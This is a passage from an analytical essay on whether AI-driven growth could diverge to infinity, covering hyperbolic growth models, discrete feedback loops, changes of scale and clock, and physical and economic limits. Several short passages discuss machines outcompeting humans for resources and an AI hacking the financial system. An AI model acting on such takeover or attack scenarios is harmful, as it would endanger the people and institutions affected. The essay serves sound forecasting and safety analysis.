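With C held constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. The curve diverges if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, for example, the curve diverges when β is 0.5 (r = 1.2), but growth keeps slowing when β is 0.9 (r = 0.8).

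This is Hanson's 1996 objection in algebra. Yudkowsky's series assumed that λ was 1 and β was 0, and Hanson replied that nobody knew β. Solomonoff had already argued, in an afterthought to his 1985 paper, that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts would share their thoughts more fully than separate scientists can. That would put λ above 1. Forecasters still disagree about whether λ exceeds β in AI research.

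Ord points out that the model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. The AI systems get cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but they don't get smarter. Since AI researchers could also work on improving intelligence, he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Two types of growth explosion

AI could also drive growth by producing goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time, so the curve diverges.

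"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" derives a Type I explosion by automating all production of goods while research continues at its old pace. Machines then make everything, including more machines, and the growth rate rises in proportion to their productivity. Suppose technology improves by 2% a year and machines building more machines initially adds 5 percentage points to growth. This contribution rises to 10 points after 35 years and 20 after 70. Because the growth rate itself grows exponentially, output grows double-exponentially.

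Automating research completes a feedback loop in which better ideas raise output, people invest the output in more capital, and the capital produces more ideas. New ideas arrive at a rate of KA^φ, where K is the stock of capital, A is the stock of ideas, and φ measures how much existing ideas help to produce new ones. Aghion and colleagues prove that this leads to a Type II explosion if φ is above zero. In a simplified version of their model, the growth rates of ideas and capital multiply to A^φ. Ideas grow faster than capital, so their growth rate exceeds the square root of that product, A^(φ/2). The returns exponent is therefore at least 1 + φ/2, which is above 1.

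In theory, even partial automation can lead to a Type II explosion. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and output still diverges if it depends strongly enough on technology. Jones has since noted on his copy that the last step of the published proof is wrong, and he credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one. The example assumes that plenty of machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. If the two are poorer substitutes, human labour becomes the bottleneck, and growth doesn't explode until machines do every task.

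The paper also questions whether φ is positive, since innovation seems to have been getting harder on average. Some of that difficulty may be specific to humans, who need more and more time to learn what others have already discovered, and an AI could absorb far more. But if the remaining ideas are harder to find, a better searcher would not change which ideas are left.

Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil as predicting a Type I explosion, which fits his insistence that growth rates stay finite. They read Vinge's 1993 essay as predicting a Type II explosion, but that reading is doubtful, since he later said that the Singularity does not require infinity.

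Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopted both types and also listed milder outcomes. One is a permanent rise in the growth rate, as in the Industrial Revolution, when world growth rose from near zero to over 2% a year.

### Loops made of steps

Every equation so far treats feedback as continuous, so that each gain in ability immediately helps to produce the next. Real loops have delays. When a microphone stands 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. When one AI system helps to build the next, the delay can be months or years.

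Ord shows that the conditions for divergence are different when a feedback loop runs in discrete steps. Suppose each trip around the loop adds A² to the level A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and after ten trips it has 209 digits. The number of digits roughly doubles with each trip, so the growth is double-exponential. But the level is finite after every trip, because finitely many finite additions have a finite sum. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one unit of time, when a loop that takes one unit per trip has only reached 2. The level is still finite after every trip even if each trip adds e^A, which makes it grow like a tower of exponentials.

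A loop made of steps can diverge only if the steps get shorter. Ord calls the time that one trip takes the generation time, T_n for the nth trip, and proves that the level diverges if and only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in level add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips around the loop finish before any given date, so the level is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, the level never passes that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish by a finite date, and the level grows past every bound.

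The halving series meets both conditions, since its steps add up to four years and each one doubles the level. The steps could shrink more slowly and still have a finite total. If the nth step takes 2/n² years, for example, they add up to about 3.3 years. If it takes 2/n years, the total grows without limit, though the first million steps take only about 29 years. According to Ord, Moravec had already noticed that the total is finite if the speed-up grows with the square of the number of generations, but not if it grows only in proportion to that number.

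A loop that fails one condition won't diverge, however easily it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two examples. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but the loop never diverges because its generation times shrink too slowly. In the second, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet the loop diverges.

Starting from 1, the first loop passes 10⁶¹⁹ in just over two years. The second diverges after about 100 years, but one year before then it has gained only about 461, in some 10²⁰⁰ trips around the loop. Ord's theorem is correct, but using it to decide which of these two loops is more worrying would pick the wrong one.

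### A floor under the generation time

The theorem is more useful when applied to loops that people might build. If every trip around a loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, so the curve cannot diverge. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops in AI development take decades, such as designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Others take months, such as improving the main training run of a new model. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself changes.

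If no doubling in the halving series can take less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, then one month each. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computing power has risen 64-fold. From then on it doubles every month, so growth is extremely fast, at about four-thousand-fold a year, but still exponential.

A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that it will diverge. In the loop that goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 42 with one trip a year, the doubling time falls from a year to about four months within three trips and keeps falling towards zero, but the loop never diverges.

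Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases:

- Phase 0: humans do the research, and progress is exponential.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: the generation time hits its floor, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
- Phase 3: the level nears a ceiling, and the curve bends into an S-shape.

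Suppose that every trip improves AI by 50% and that a trip takes a year when humans do the research. In phase 1, each trip is 10% shorter than the last. Without a floor, the level would diverge after exactly ten years. With a floor of one month, phase 1 ends after 24 trips and 9.2 years, when AI has improved about 17,000-fold. By year 10 it has improved about 650,000-fold, and in phase 2 it keeps improving 130-fold a year until a ceiling slows it. In Trammell and Korinek's terms, the floor turns a Type II explosion into a permanent rise in the growth rate.

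The phases depend on every trip improving AI by the same proportion, which Ord finds plausible but does not derive. If later trips bring smaller proportional improvements, phase 2 is slower than exponential. If they bring larger ones, growth stays super-exponential even at the floor but never diverges. Ord regards super-exponential growth without divergence as the default once a model includes the steps, whereas it was an unusual case in the continuous equations.

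Ord also posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, but no published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One possible objection is that AI companies don't improve their systems in separate generations. Many teams make overlapping changes, some of which take effect at once. Ord anticipates part of this with an equation that has a delay but no steps, in which the current rate of progress depends on the level some time T ago. During any period of length T, the rate depends only on levels from before that period, so the curve can rise only a finite amount. A fixed delay therefore rules out divergence just as a fixed step does. The objection still applies if some fast loop can keep improving AI on its own. Ord doubts this because of a judgement about AI engineering, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

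The generation time rules out infinity, which a critic might say hardly anyone expected, but it also limits how close to t* the continuous equations can be trusted. On a hyperbola with four years to go, the level rises eightfold by the time six months remain, and the next doubling takes three months. If a trip around the loop also takes three months, the formula from then on has the technology doubling faster than its improvements can feed back. If a trip takes a day, this happens two days before t*, after a 730-fold rise. A forecaster therefore needs to know the generation time to judge how far to believe a diverging curve, and Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report theirs.

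## Can a change of scale or clock remove the vertical part?

Kevin Kelly has argued that the Singularity is an illusion created by how people graph progress. His argument works for exponential curves but not for a hyperbola, which diverges at the same date under most changes of scale. Some measures and some clocks do remove the divergence.

### The Singularity that is always near

Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed and turns explosive beyond the "knee" of the curve. Amit Patel's blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knee, only an apparent bend that moves with the scale of the graph. Observers at any date will think the bend has only just happened.

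Kelly developed the point a year later in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He concluded that people in 3006 will still see a Singularity approaching, and called it a "traveling mirage".

Kelly's main example was "Countdown to Singularity", a chart from Kurzweil's book that plots major events in biological and technological history, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's line stopped some decades short of the present. When the writer Kevin Drum extended it, the Singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the Singularity was happening in 1800.

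Kurzweil replied that it is invalid to extend a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. On such an axis, the period from 100 years ago to 10 years ago is as wide as the period from 10 years ago to one year ago, and the present is infinitely far away. Whoever draws the chart chooses the zero date, and a line that slopes down towards the present will appear to head for that date. Kurzweil said he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated.

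Kelly's argument is about rates of change, so it does not settle whether some particular level of technology is special. When he reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that the rules by which a society organises itself can shift abruptly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly, and that such shifts are real however the axes are scaled. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had confused the two ideas, and said that such a transition could come any day.

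### A hyperbola keeps its date

On a simple hyperbola, the time left before t* is 1 divided by the current growth rate. Suppose observers in three years measure the growth rate and use this rule to predict a divergence date. In the table, the hyperbola diverges in year 1000 and the exponential always grows at 2.5% a year.

| Year of measurement | Growth rate on the hyperbola | Predicted date | Growth rate on the exponential | Predicted date |
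|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1000 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 800 | 0.5% | 1000 | 2.5% | 840 |
| 960 | 2.5% | 1000 | 2.5% | 1000 |

Observers on the exponential always predict a date 40 years away, which is Kelly's mirage, while all three observers on the hyperbola predict the same year. The observers in year 960 measure the same growth rate on both curves, so they need an older measurement to tell which curve they are on.

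Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) gives a real example from the long-run growth of the world economy. An ancient Egyptian, a Roman and a Victorian, each using the economic data of their own time, would all have predicted infinite output within a century or two of the early 21st century. The trend broke around 1960, when the economy's doubling time stopped shrinking. A fixed date shows that the divergence is a real feature of the curve, but growth can still leave the curve before that date.

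Alexander's graph also had a logarithmic time axis, with 2020 as its arbitrary zero, but he found a similar pattern when he plotted the economy's doubling time against its size. That version contains no dates, so unlike Kurzweil's chart, it doesn't depend on the observer's own date. An exponential gives a flat line on such a graph, while a hyperbola gives a falling one.

The countdown chart is closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, Korotayev refitted a version based on Theodore Modis's list of milestones. The number of milestones per year followed 2.054/(2029 − t) almost exactly, where t is the year and 2029, the divergence date, was estimated from the data. If the formula is right, Kelly was wrong about Franklin, because the expected wait for the next milestone in 1800 would have been about 110 years,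 and a chart with its zero at 1800 would have levelled off near that figure.

This assumes that Franklin would have chosen the same milestones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Jürgen Schmidhuber suspected that people give equal space in memory to periods that double in length with each step into the past. Milestones chosen this way produce a hyperbola that diverges at about the date the list is compiled. Schmidhuber imagined historians in 1525 who noted the printing press around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If they had kept halving the interval, they would have expected history to converge around 1540.

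In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic series, but argues that real acceleration is the main explanation for this one. The close fit does little to show whether he is right, because old events barely constrain the divergence date, t*. Moving t* by a century changes the predicted rate two million years ago by 0.005%. The estimate of t* therefore depends on the last few milestones, which a bias towards recent events would distort most. Comparing lists compiled in different centuries would be a better test for this bias.

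### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

People can also change the vertical axis by choosing a different measure of progress. In a Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten observed that chess programs' Elo ratings had risen along a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind the programs grew exponentially. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points in their games.

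Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating every rating gives a scale that predicts the same results and on which progress is exponential. He still considered Elo more natural, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

Ord regards playing strength as more fundamental than Elo rating. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and Elo is a logarithm of strength. Felten put the programs' historical progress at about 50 Elo points a year, so their odds against a fixed opponent doubled every 2.4 years. Chess programs therefore improved linearly if measured by Elo and exponentially if measured by strength, and both descriptions are correct.

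Taking logarithms can't remove a divergence, though it can make one look much less steep. Suppose that playing strength follows a hyperbola that diverges at t*, 40 years from now. Strength doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and each doubling adds 120 Elo points. The rating rises by 120 points in the first 20 years and by 640 in the first 39. It gains another 3,000 points between one year and one second before t*, and it passes every higher finite level in the last second.

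Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. If two measures are similar, either both diverge on the same date or neither does, even though growth may be exponential on one and linear on the other. The returns exponent also depends on the measure. If A follows dA/dt = kA^r, then for any positive p, A^p follows an equation of the same form with exponent 1 + (r − 1)/p. Squaring A changes an exponent of 2 to 1.5, and taking the square root of A changes it to 3, but the exponent stays above 1 and t* doesn't move.

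### Infinite on one scale, 100% on another

A divergence can disappear if the new measure has an upper limit. Ord's example is mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks, and its success rate starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month. Its mean time between failures starts at 10 hours, reaches 20 hours after five months and 100 hours after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the success rate reaches 100%. The time between failures follows an exact hyperbola even though the success rate rises in a straight line.

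Nothing physically impossible happens in month ten, because a system can in principle do one kind of task without ever failing. Ord therefore borrows a distinction from physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, one that a better choice of coordinates removes. The singularity at the centre is an essential one, which no change of coordinates removes. (Mathematicians use "essential singularity" in a different sense, the one that may lie behind von Neumann's remark.)

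The infinite time between failures is a coordinate singularity. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, could become infinite in much the same way. Ord doubts that growth in such measures would drive an intelligence explosion. A system that runs longer without a mistake does not necessarily build its successor faster.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used chess to show how a choice of scale can create a divergence. Suppose perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1, and a program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one year. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same program's intelligence becomes infinite at the end of the year. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5.

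But he also noted that tiny differences near the top might decide which agents survive or hold power. Small differences in reliability, for example, can have large effects. A system that succeeds at 99% of its steps completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99.9% completes it about 90% of the time. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the chance of finishing the job. A coordinate singularity can therefore accompany an important practical change.

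Algebra alone can't establish that a divergence in AI is essential. Any quantity A that goes to infinity has a bounded counterpart, such as 1 − 1/A, which approaches 1. Physicists could settle the question for black holes because they can calculate the curvature of space-time in ways that don't depend on the coordinates. Nobody has an equivalent measure for intelligence, and researchers don't agree on what its units should be. Anyone who forecasts a divergence therefore has to explain why the diverging measure is the one that matters.

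### Two clocks

The horizontal axis can also change from calendar time to the machines' subjective time. The halving series ends after four calendar years, but in subjective time every doubling takes two years and the series never ends.

| Doublings completed | Time on the machines' clock | Calendar time left before t* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 years | 4 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 34 hours |
| 20 | 40 years | 2 minutes |
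| 30 | 60 years | 0.12 seconds |

Hutter calls the software intelligences that take part in such a process insiders, and the ordinary humans who watch it outsiders. If computing speeds up hyperbolically, the insiders' infinite future fits into a finite stretch of calendar time. If their virtual surroundings speed up with them, they notice nothing unusual unless they look at the outside world, which seems to slow down and finally stop. Kelly's argument is right for these insiders, because their curve is an exponential, which has no special point.

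Hutter compares this to a fall into a black hole, with the roles of insider and outsider reversed. An astronaut who falls in crosses the horizon after a finite time by their own watch, but a distant observer never sees the crossing. In the speed explosion, outsiders reach t* after a finite time by their clock, but insiders never reach it by theirs.

A change of clock doesn't always remove the divergence. Let A be the researchers' speed relative to humans. Their subjective time, τ, then runs A times as fast as calendar time, so dA/dt = kA^r becomes

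dA/dτ = kA^(r−1).

Changing to the insiders' clock lowers the returns exponent by 1. An exponent of 2 becomes 1, which gives the exponential in the table. An exponent of 3 becomes 2, so the curve diverges for insiders as well.

If the exponent is between 1 and 2, insiders see progress slow down while outsiders see it diverge. For example, if each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years by the insiders' own clock, but the infinite series fits into eight calendar years. AI researchers could sincerely report that easy discoveries were becoming scarce just as the outside world ran out of time to respond.

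All this assumes that the research happens entirely at the machines' speed. Hutter's insiders still need factories in the physical world to build their computers. If no doubling can take less than a calendar month, insiders who are 64 times as fast as humans wait more than five of their own years for the next one, and at 1,024 times they wait 85 years. The same minimum doubling time that limits outsiders to seeing exponential growth makes progress seem slower and slower to insiders as they speed up.

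### People who keep human speed

Outsiders could record what the insiders do and replay it in slow motion, but Hutter expects them to fall further and further behind. In the halving series, the machines do 20 years of work in the 34 hours between the tenth and twentieth doublings, so replaying it all at human speed would take 20 years. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow, and outsiders could measure only rough statistical properties.

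Insiders could choose to slow down and explain themselves, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount of information. Hutter thinks connecting brains to computers would help only for a while, because the artificial part would soon do most of the thinking. He also suggests that the insiders' activity might look like random noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise. That argument is weaker, because insiders could supply the key for decompressing it, though speed would still be a barrier.

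Hutter concludes that perhaps nobody would experience an intelligence explosion, because insiders would find their own pace normal and outsiders would soon be unable to tell intelligence from mere speed. So he asks in what sense an explosion would have happened. But outsiders don't have to follow the machines' thinking to feel its effects. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers take over more and more matter. Outsiders could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but in an outward one they would compete with the machines for resources and probably lose.

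The insiders' clock should therefore not reassure people who live by the calendar. In the halving series, the machines are at most four times as fast as humans for the first three and a half of the four years. Almost all the time people have to follow events and intervene falls in that period, before the curve looks vertical.

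## Where would a near-vertical curve bend?

A minimum generation time is one of several limits that could stop a curve from diverging. Others include the laws of physics, the supply of chips, slow experiments and work that only people can do. The effect of each limit depends on whether it caps the level of technology, the slope or the growth rate.

The table shows how a cap on the growth rate and a cap on the slope would change the hyperbola dA/dt = 0.5A², which starts at level 1 and, without a cap, diverges after two years.

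| Brake | Begins to act at | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.998 years | 1.999998 years |
| At most one doubling a month | level 17 | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
| At most 50 units a year | level 10 | 21.6 years | 20,000 years |

Capping either the growth rate or the slope removes the divergence. With a capped growth rate, the curve becomes a fast exponential that reaches 1,000 less than five months later than the uncapped curve, while a capped slope produces a straight line. Neither cap limits how high the technology can eventually go.

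### How high is the ceiling?

With a ceiling K, so that dA/dt = 0.5A²(1 − A/K), the time to reach level A becomes

t = 2(1 − 1/A) + (2/K) ln[A(K − 1)/(K − A)].

The first term is the time without a ceiling, and the second is the delay that the ceiling causes.

| Ceiling | Reaches 5 | Reaches 1,000 | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.04 years | never | 6.7 months |
| 2,000 | 1.60 years | 2.006 years | 1 day |
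| 1,000,000 | 1.60 years | 1.998 years | 3 minutes |
| None | 1.60 years | 1.998 years | no minimum |

With a ceiling of 10, the curve takes 2.04 years to reach level 5, instead of 1.6 without a ceiling, and another seven months to reach 9. With a ceiling of a million, it reaches 1,000 only seven minutes later than it would with no ceiling. Neither curve diverges, but people living through the second would hardly notice the difference between it and one that did.

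On all these curves, the growth rate keeps rising until the level reaches half of the ceiling K, when only one doubling remains. So accelerating growth is not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

In his comment on Vinge for Hanson's 1998 discussion, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford gave a general reason to expect a bend. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly. Power and support systems fail, and anyone who raced ahead would still have to protect their physical needs from an outraged majority.

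The ceiling in the table is a resistive term, because the equation can also be written as 0.5A² − (0.5/K)A³. When K is a million, the resistance removes the infinity but delays the curve by only seven minutes. Some kinds of resistance don't remove the infinity. If breakdowns destroy technology at a rate of 10% a year, the equation is dA/dt = 0.5A² − 0.1A, and the curve still diverges, after 2.23 years instead of two. To remove the infinity, Benford's term has to grow faster than the feedback it opposes, and it has to be large enough for anyone to notice its effect.

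### Physical limits

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. If all the computer's mass counts as energy, through E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each then runs more slowly. Entropy sets a separate limit on memory.

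Lloyd cautioned that engineers might never reach these limits. Ordinary computers fall far short because almost all their energy is tied up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of particles to store one bit.

This is an extremely high cap on the level of computing per kilogram. Suppose a one-kilogram computer starts at 10¹⁶ operations a second, the top of Kurzweil's range for the human brain. Its speed can double about 115 times before it reaches the limit, which would take about 230 years at one doubling every two years. In the halving series, it would reach the limit about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ seconds before t*. Light crosses less than a thousandth of the width of a proton in that time. If such a series began, some other limit would stop it long before this one did.

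A civilisation can get around a limit per kilogram by using more kilograms, but it has to reach them first. If it expands in every direction at close to the speed of light, its volume grows with the cube of time. The volume's percentage growth rate therefore falls towards zero, from 3% a year after a century to 0.3% after a millennium. In the long run, the speed of light rules out even exponential growth in resources, though not in what people do with each kilogram. It has little bearing on a takeoff that lasts months or years, since light crosses the solar system in hours.

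### Chips, algorithms and data

Practical limits are much lower. The philosopher David Thorstad lists several for chips in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Packing more transistors into the same area makes circuits overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits cap how far one kind of chip can improve.

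The supply of chips instead caps the slope of the curve. A fixed set of factories makes a fixed number of chips a year, so the stock of computing power grows in a straight line at best until someone builds more factories. The cap is temporary, but raising it requires mines, machine tools and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

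Algorithms also have speed limits. If a program spends a tenth of its time on a step that nobody can speed up, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast, even if an AI makes every other step instantaneous. A different algorithm might remove this limit by doing without the slow step, but some problems require a minimum amount of work that no algorithm can avoid.

AI systems also learn from data, and developers could run out of useful human writing, though so far they have found new ways to generate data whenever this seemed close. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a more radical limit, the "Abstraction Barrier", which it attributes to Lerchner. On this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on the products of human thought cannot go beyond human concepts, because discovering new ones requires an agent that experiences the world. That would limit what AI can do, but the limit might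 not be low, since a machine could combine existing concepts far more widely than any person. The premise about experience is philosophically contested, and nobody has measured such a barrier.

### Experiments that take fixed time

Faster thinking won't shorten some experiments, such as a year-long test of how a material ages. These experiments set a minimum generation time, and if each generation brings at most a fixed proportional improvement, they also cap the growth rate.

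Researchers can often reduce the number of rounds, however, by planning and paying for more tests at once. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a material starts to fail, among 1,024 possibilities, and each test takes a year. If it tests one temperature at a time and halves the range each year, it needs ten years. With 31 tests at once, it can divide the range by 32 each year and finish in two. With 1,023 tests at once, it finishes in one year, which is the minimum because a single test takes that long.

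*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that fields that rely heavily on physical experiments could often still make dramatic progress if they received enormously more cognitive labour. This is plausible where researchers currently choose experiments badly or analyse them slowly. It is less plausible where each experiment depends on the result of the last, as when doctors wait to see whether a treatment prevents a disease of old age before they design the next trial.

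### Weak links

Economists have also studied how tasks that stay slow can limit progress even as others speed up. Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. For example, a company that sells phones has to design, manufacture and market them, and a perfect design is of little use if the factory isn't running.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe how easily one task can make up for another by a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, the economy needs every task, and an infinite amount of one still leaves total output finite. Making tasks that account for a share s of GDP infinitely productive multiplies output by

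(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then take half of all paid labour, or a third of GDP, as a stand-in for cognitive work and suppose that machines become infinitely productive at it. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These numbers depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same automation would more than triple GDP, and at 1 it would make GDP infinite. The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks constant. If the displaced workers moved into those tasks and raised their output by half, GDP would rise much more, by nearly 80%.

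A fixed set of weak links caps the level of output. If people slowly get better at those tasks, output can keep growing, but eventually only as fast as they improve. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year.

Over time, though, machines may take over the weak links too. In the full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but if 3% of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a long time and then falls to 0.5%. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to American business since 1950, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so economic data from that period would not show which one the economy was heading for. Income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend.

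They also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026), in a talk titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave a newer figure of 13% for 2040 and concluded that growth could explode, but slowly.

Historical evidence gives the weak-link theory some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at around 2% a year, as it had since 1870. The measurements behind the model are shakier. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, which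 they call a heroic step. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but rejects its timing. The author expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030, after which σ would matter much less because most of the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. On these assumptions, growth reaches at least 30% a year by 2040. The weakest step is the inference from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to similar progress on physical ones, which the post supports only with early results in robotics. But the post is right that the crux is how soon machines can do the last human tasks. The survey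 in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that another recent model also produces a divergence despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

AI research has weak links of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the case in which some research tasks still need humans. When AI improves by 1%, research capacity eventually rises by the smaller of two percentages. One is the growth in effective computing power, and the other is the rise in the limit set by human-only tasks as AI takes over more of them. Suppose these are 1% and 0.7%, and that duplicated effort reduces any gain in capacity to 70% of its size. The human tasks are then the bottleneck, and research output rises by 0.49%. If each 1% improvement also makes further progress 0.6% harder, growth slows because difficulty rises faster than output. Without the human tasks, output would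 rise by 0.7% and growth would explode.

In the essay the talk draws on, Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software could hack the financial system while GDP was still growing at 2%.

### Does knowing that growth must end tell us when?

Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Korotayev refitted with a hyperbola, thinks technological history follows a logistic curve. In his view, past acceleration is the lower half of an S, and the intervals between milestones will start to lengthen. Thorstad cites Modis's warning that people who project an accelerating trend tend to overlook the chance that it will flatten, as world population growth did.

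Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) accepts that all such growth must end but argues that this doesn't help predict when. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.) Forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, but both trends continued. Early in 2026, a team at Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a slowdown, but the next AI model released did not follow the predicted curve.

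Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts succeed. But his account of the airspeed record includes a bend that an engineer and an economist could have foreseen, since they understood what was driving the trend. Propellers gave way to jets and then to ramjets, each with its own S-curve, and the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for the next step. Alexander recommends forecasting from this kind of understanding wherever possible.

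Without such understanding, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. These estimates depend on the starting date, so someone who thinks a new training method began a different trend two years ago would put the chance of that trend ending within two years at 50%.

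Fitting an S-curve to early data reveals almost nothing about its ceiling. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by only 1% when the level is a hundredth of the ceiling, and by 10% when it is a tenth. A forecaster who can measure growth rates only to within 10% cannot distinguish a ceiling ten times the present level from one a million times the present level. Modis may be right about the shape, but we can't tell from the shape alone whether the curve bends before or after machines surpass people.

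### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, though he does not say this is physically impossible. He argues that its defenders assume extraordinary growth sustained for a long time, and so need correspondingly strong evidence. For example, in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

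Three of Thorstad's other four objections are that progress would be slowed by bottlenecks, by physical constraints, and by good ideas becoming harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and he thinks AI researchers would face the same problem.

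His remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. One reply is that the linear gains in chess and Go depend on measuring skill in Elo ratings, but this doesn't obviously work for protein folding or weather prediction.

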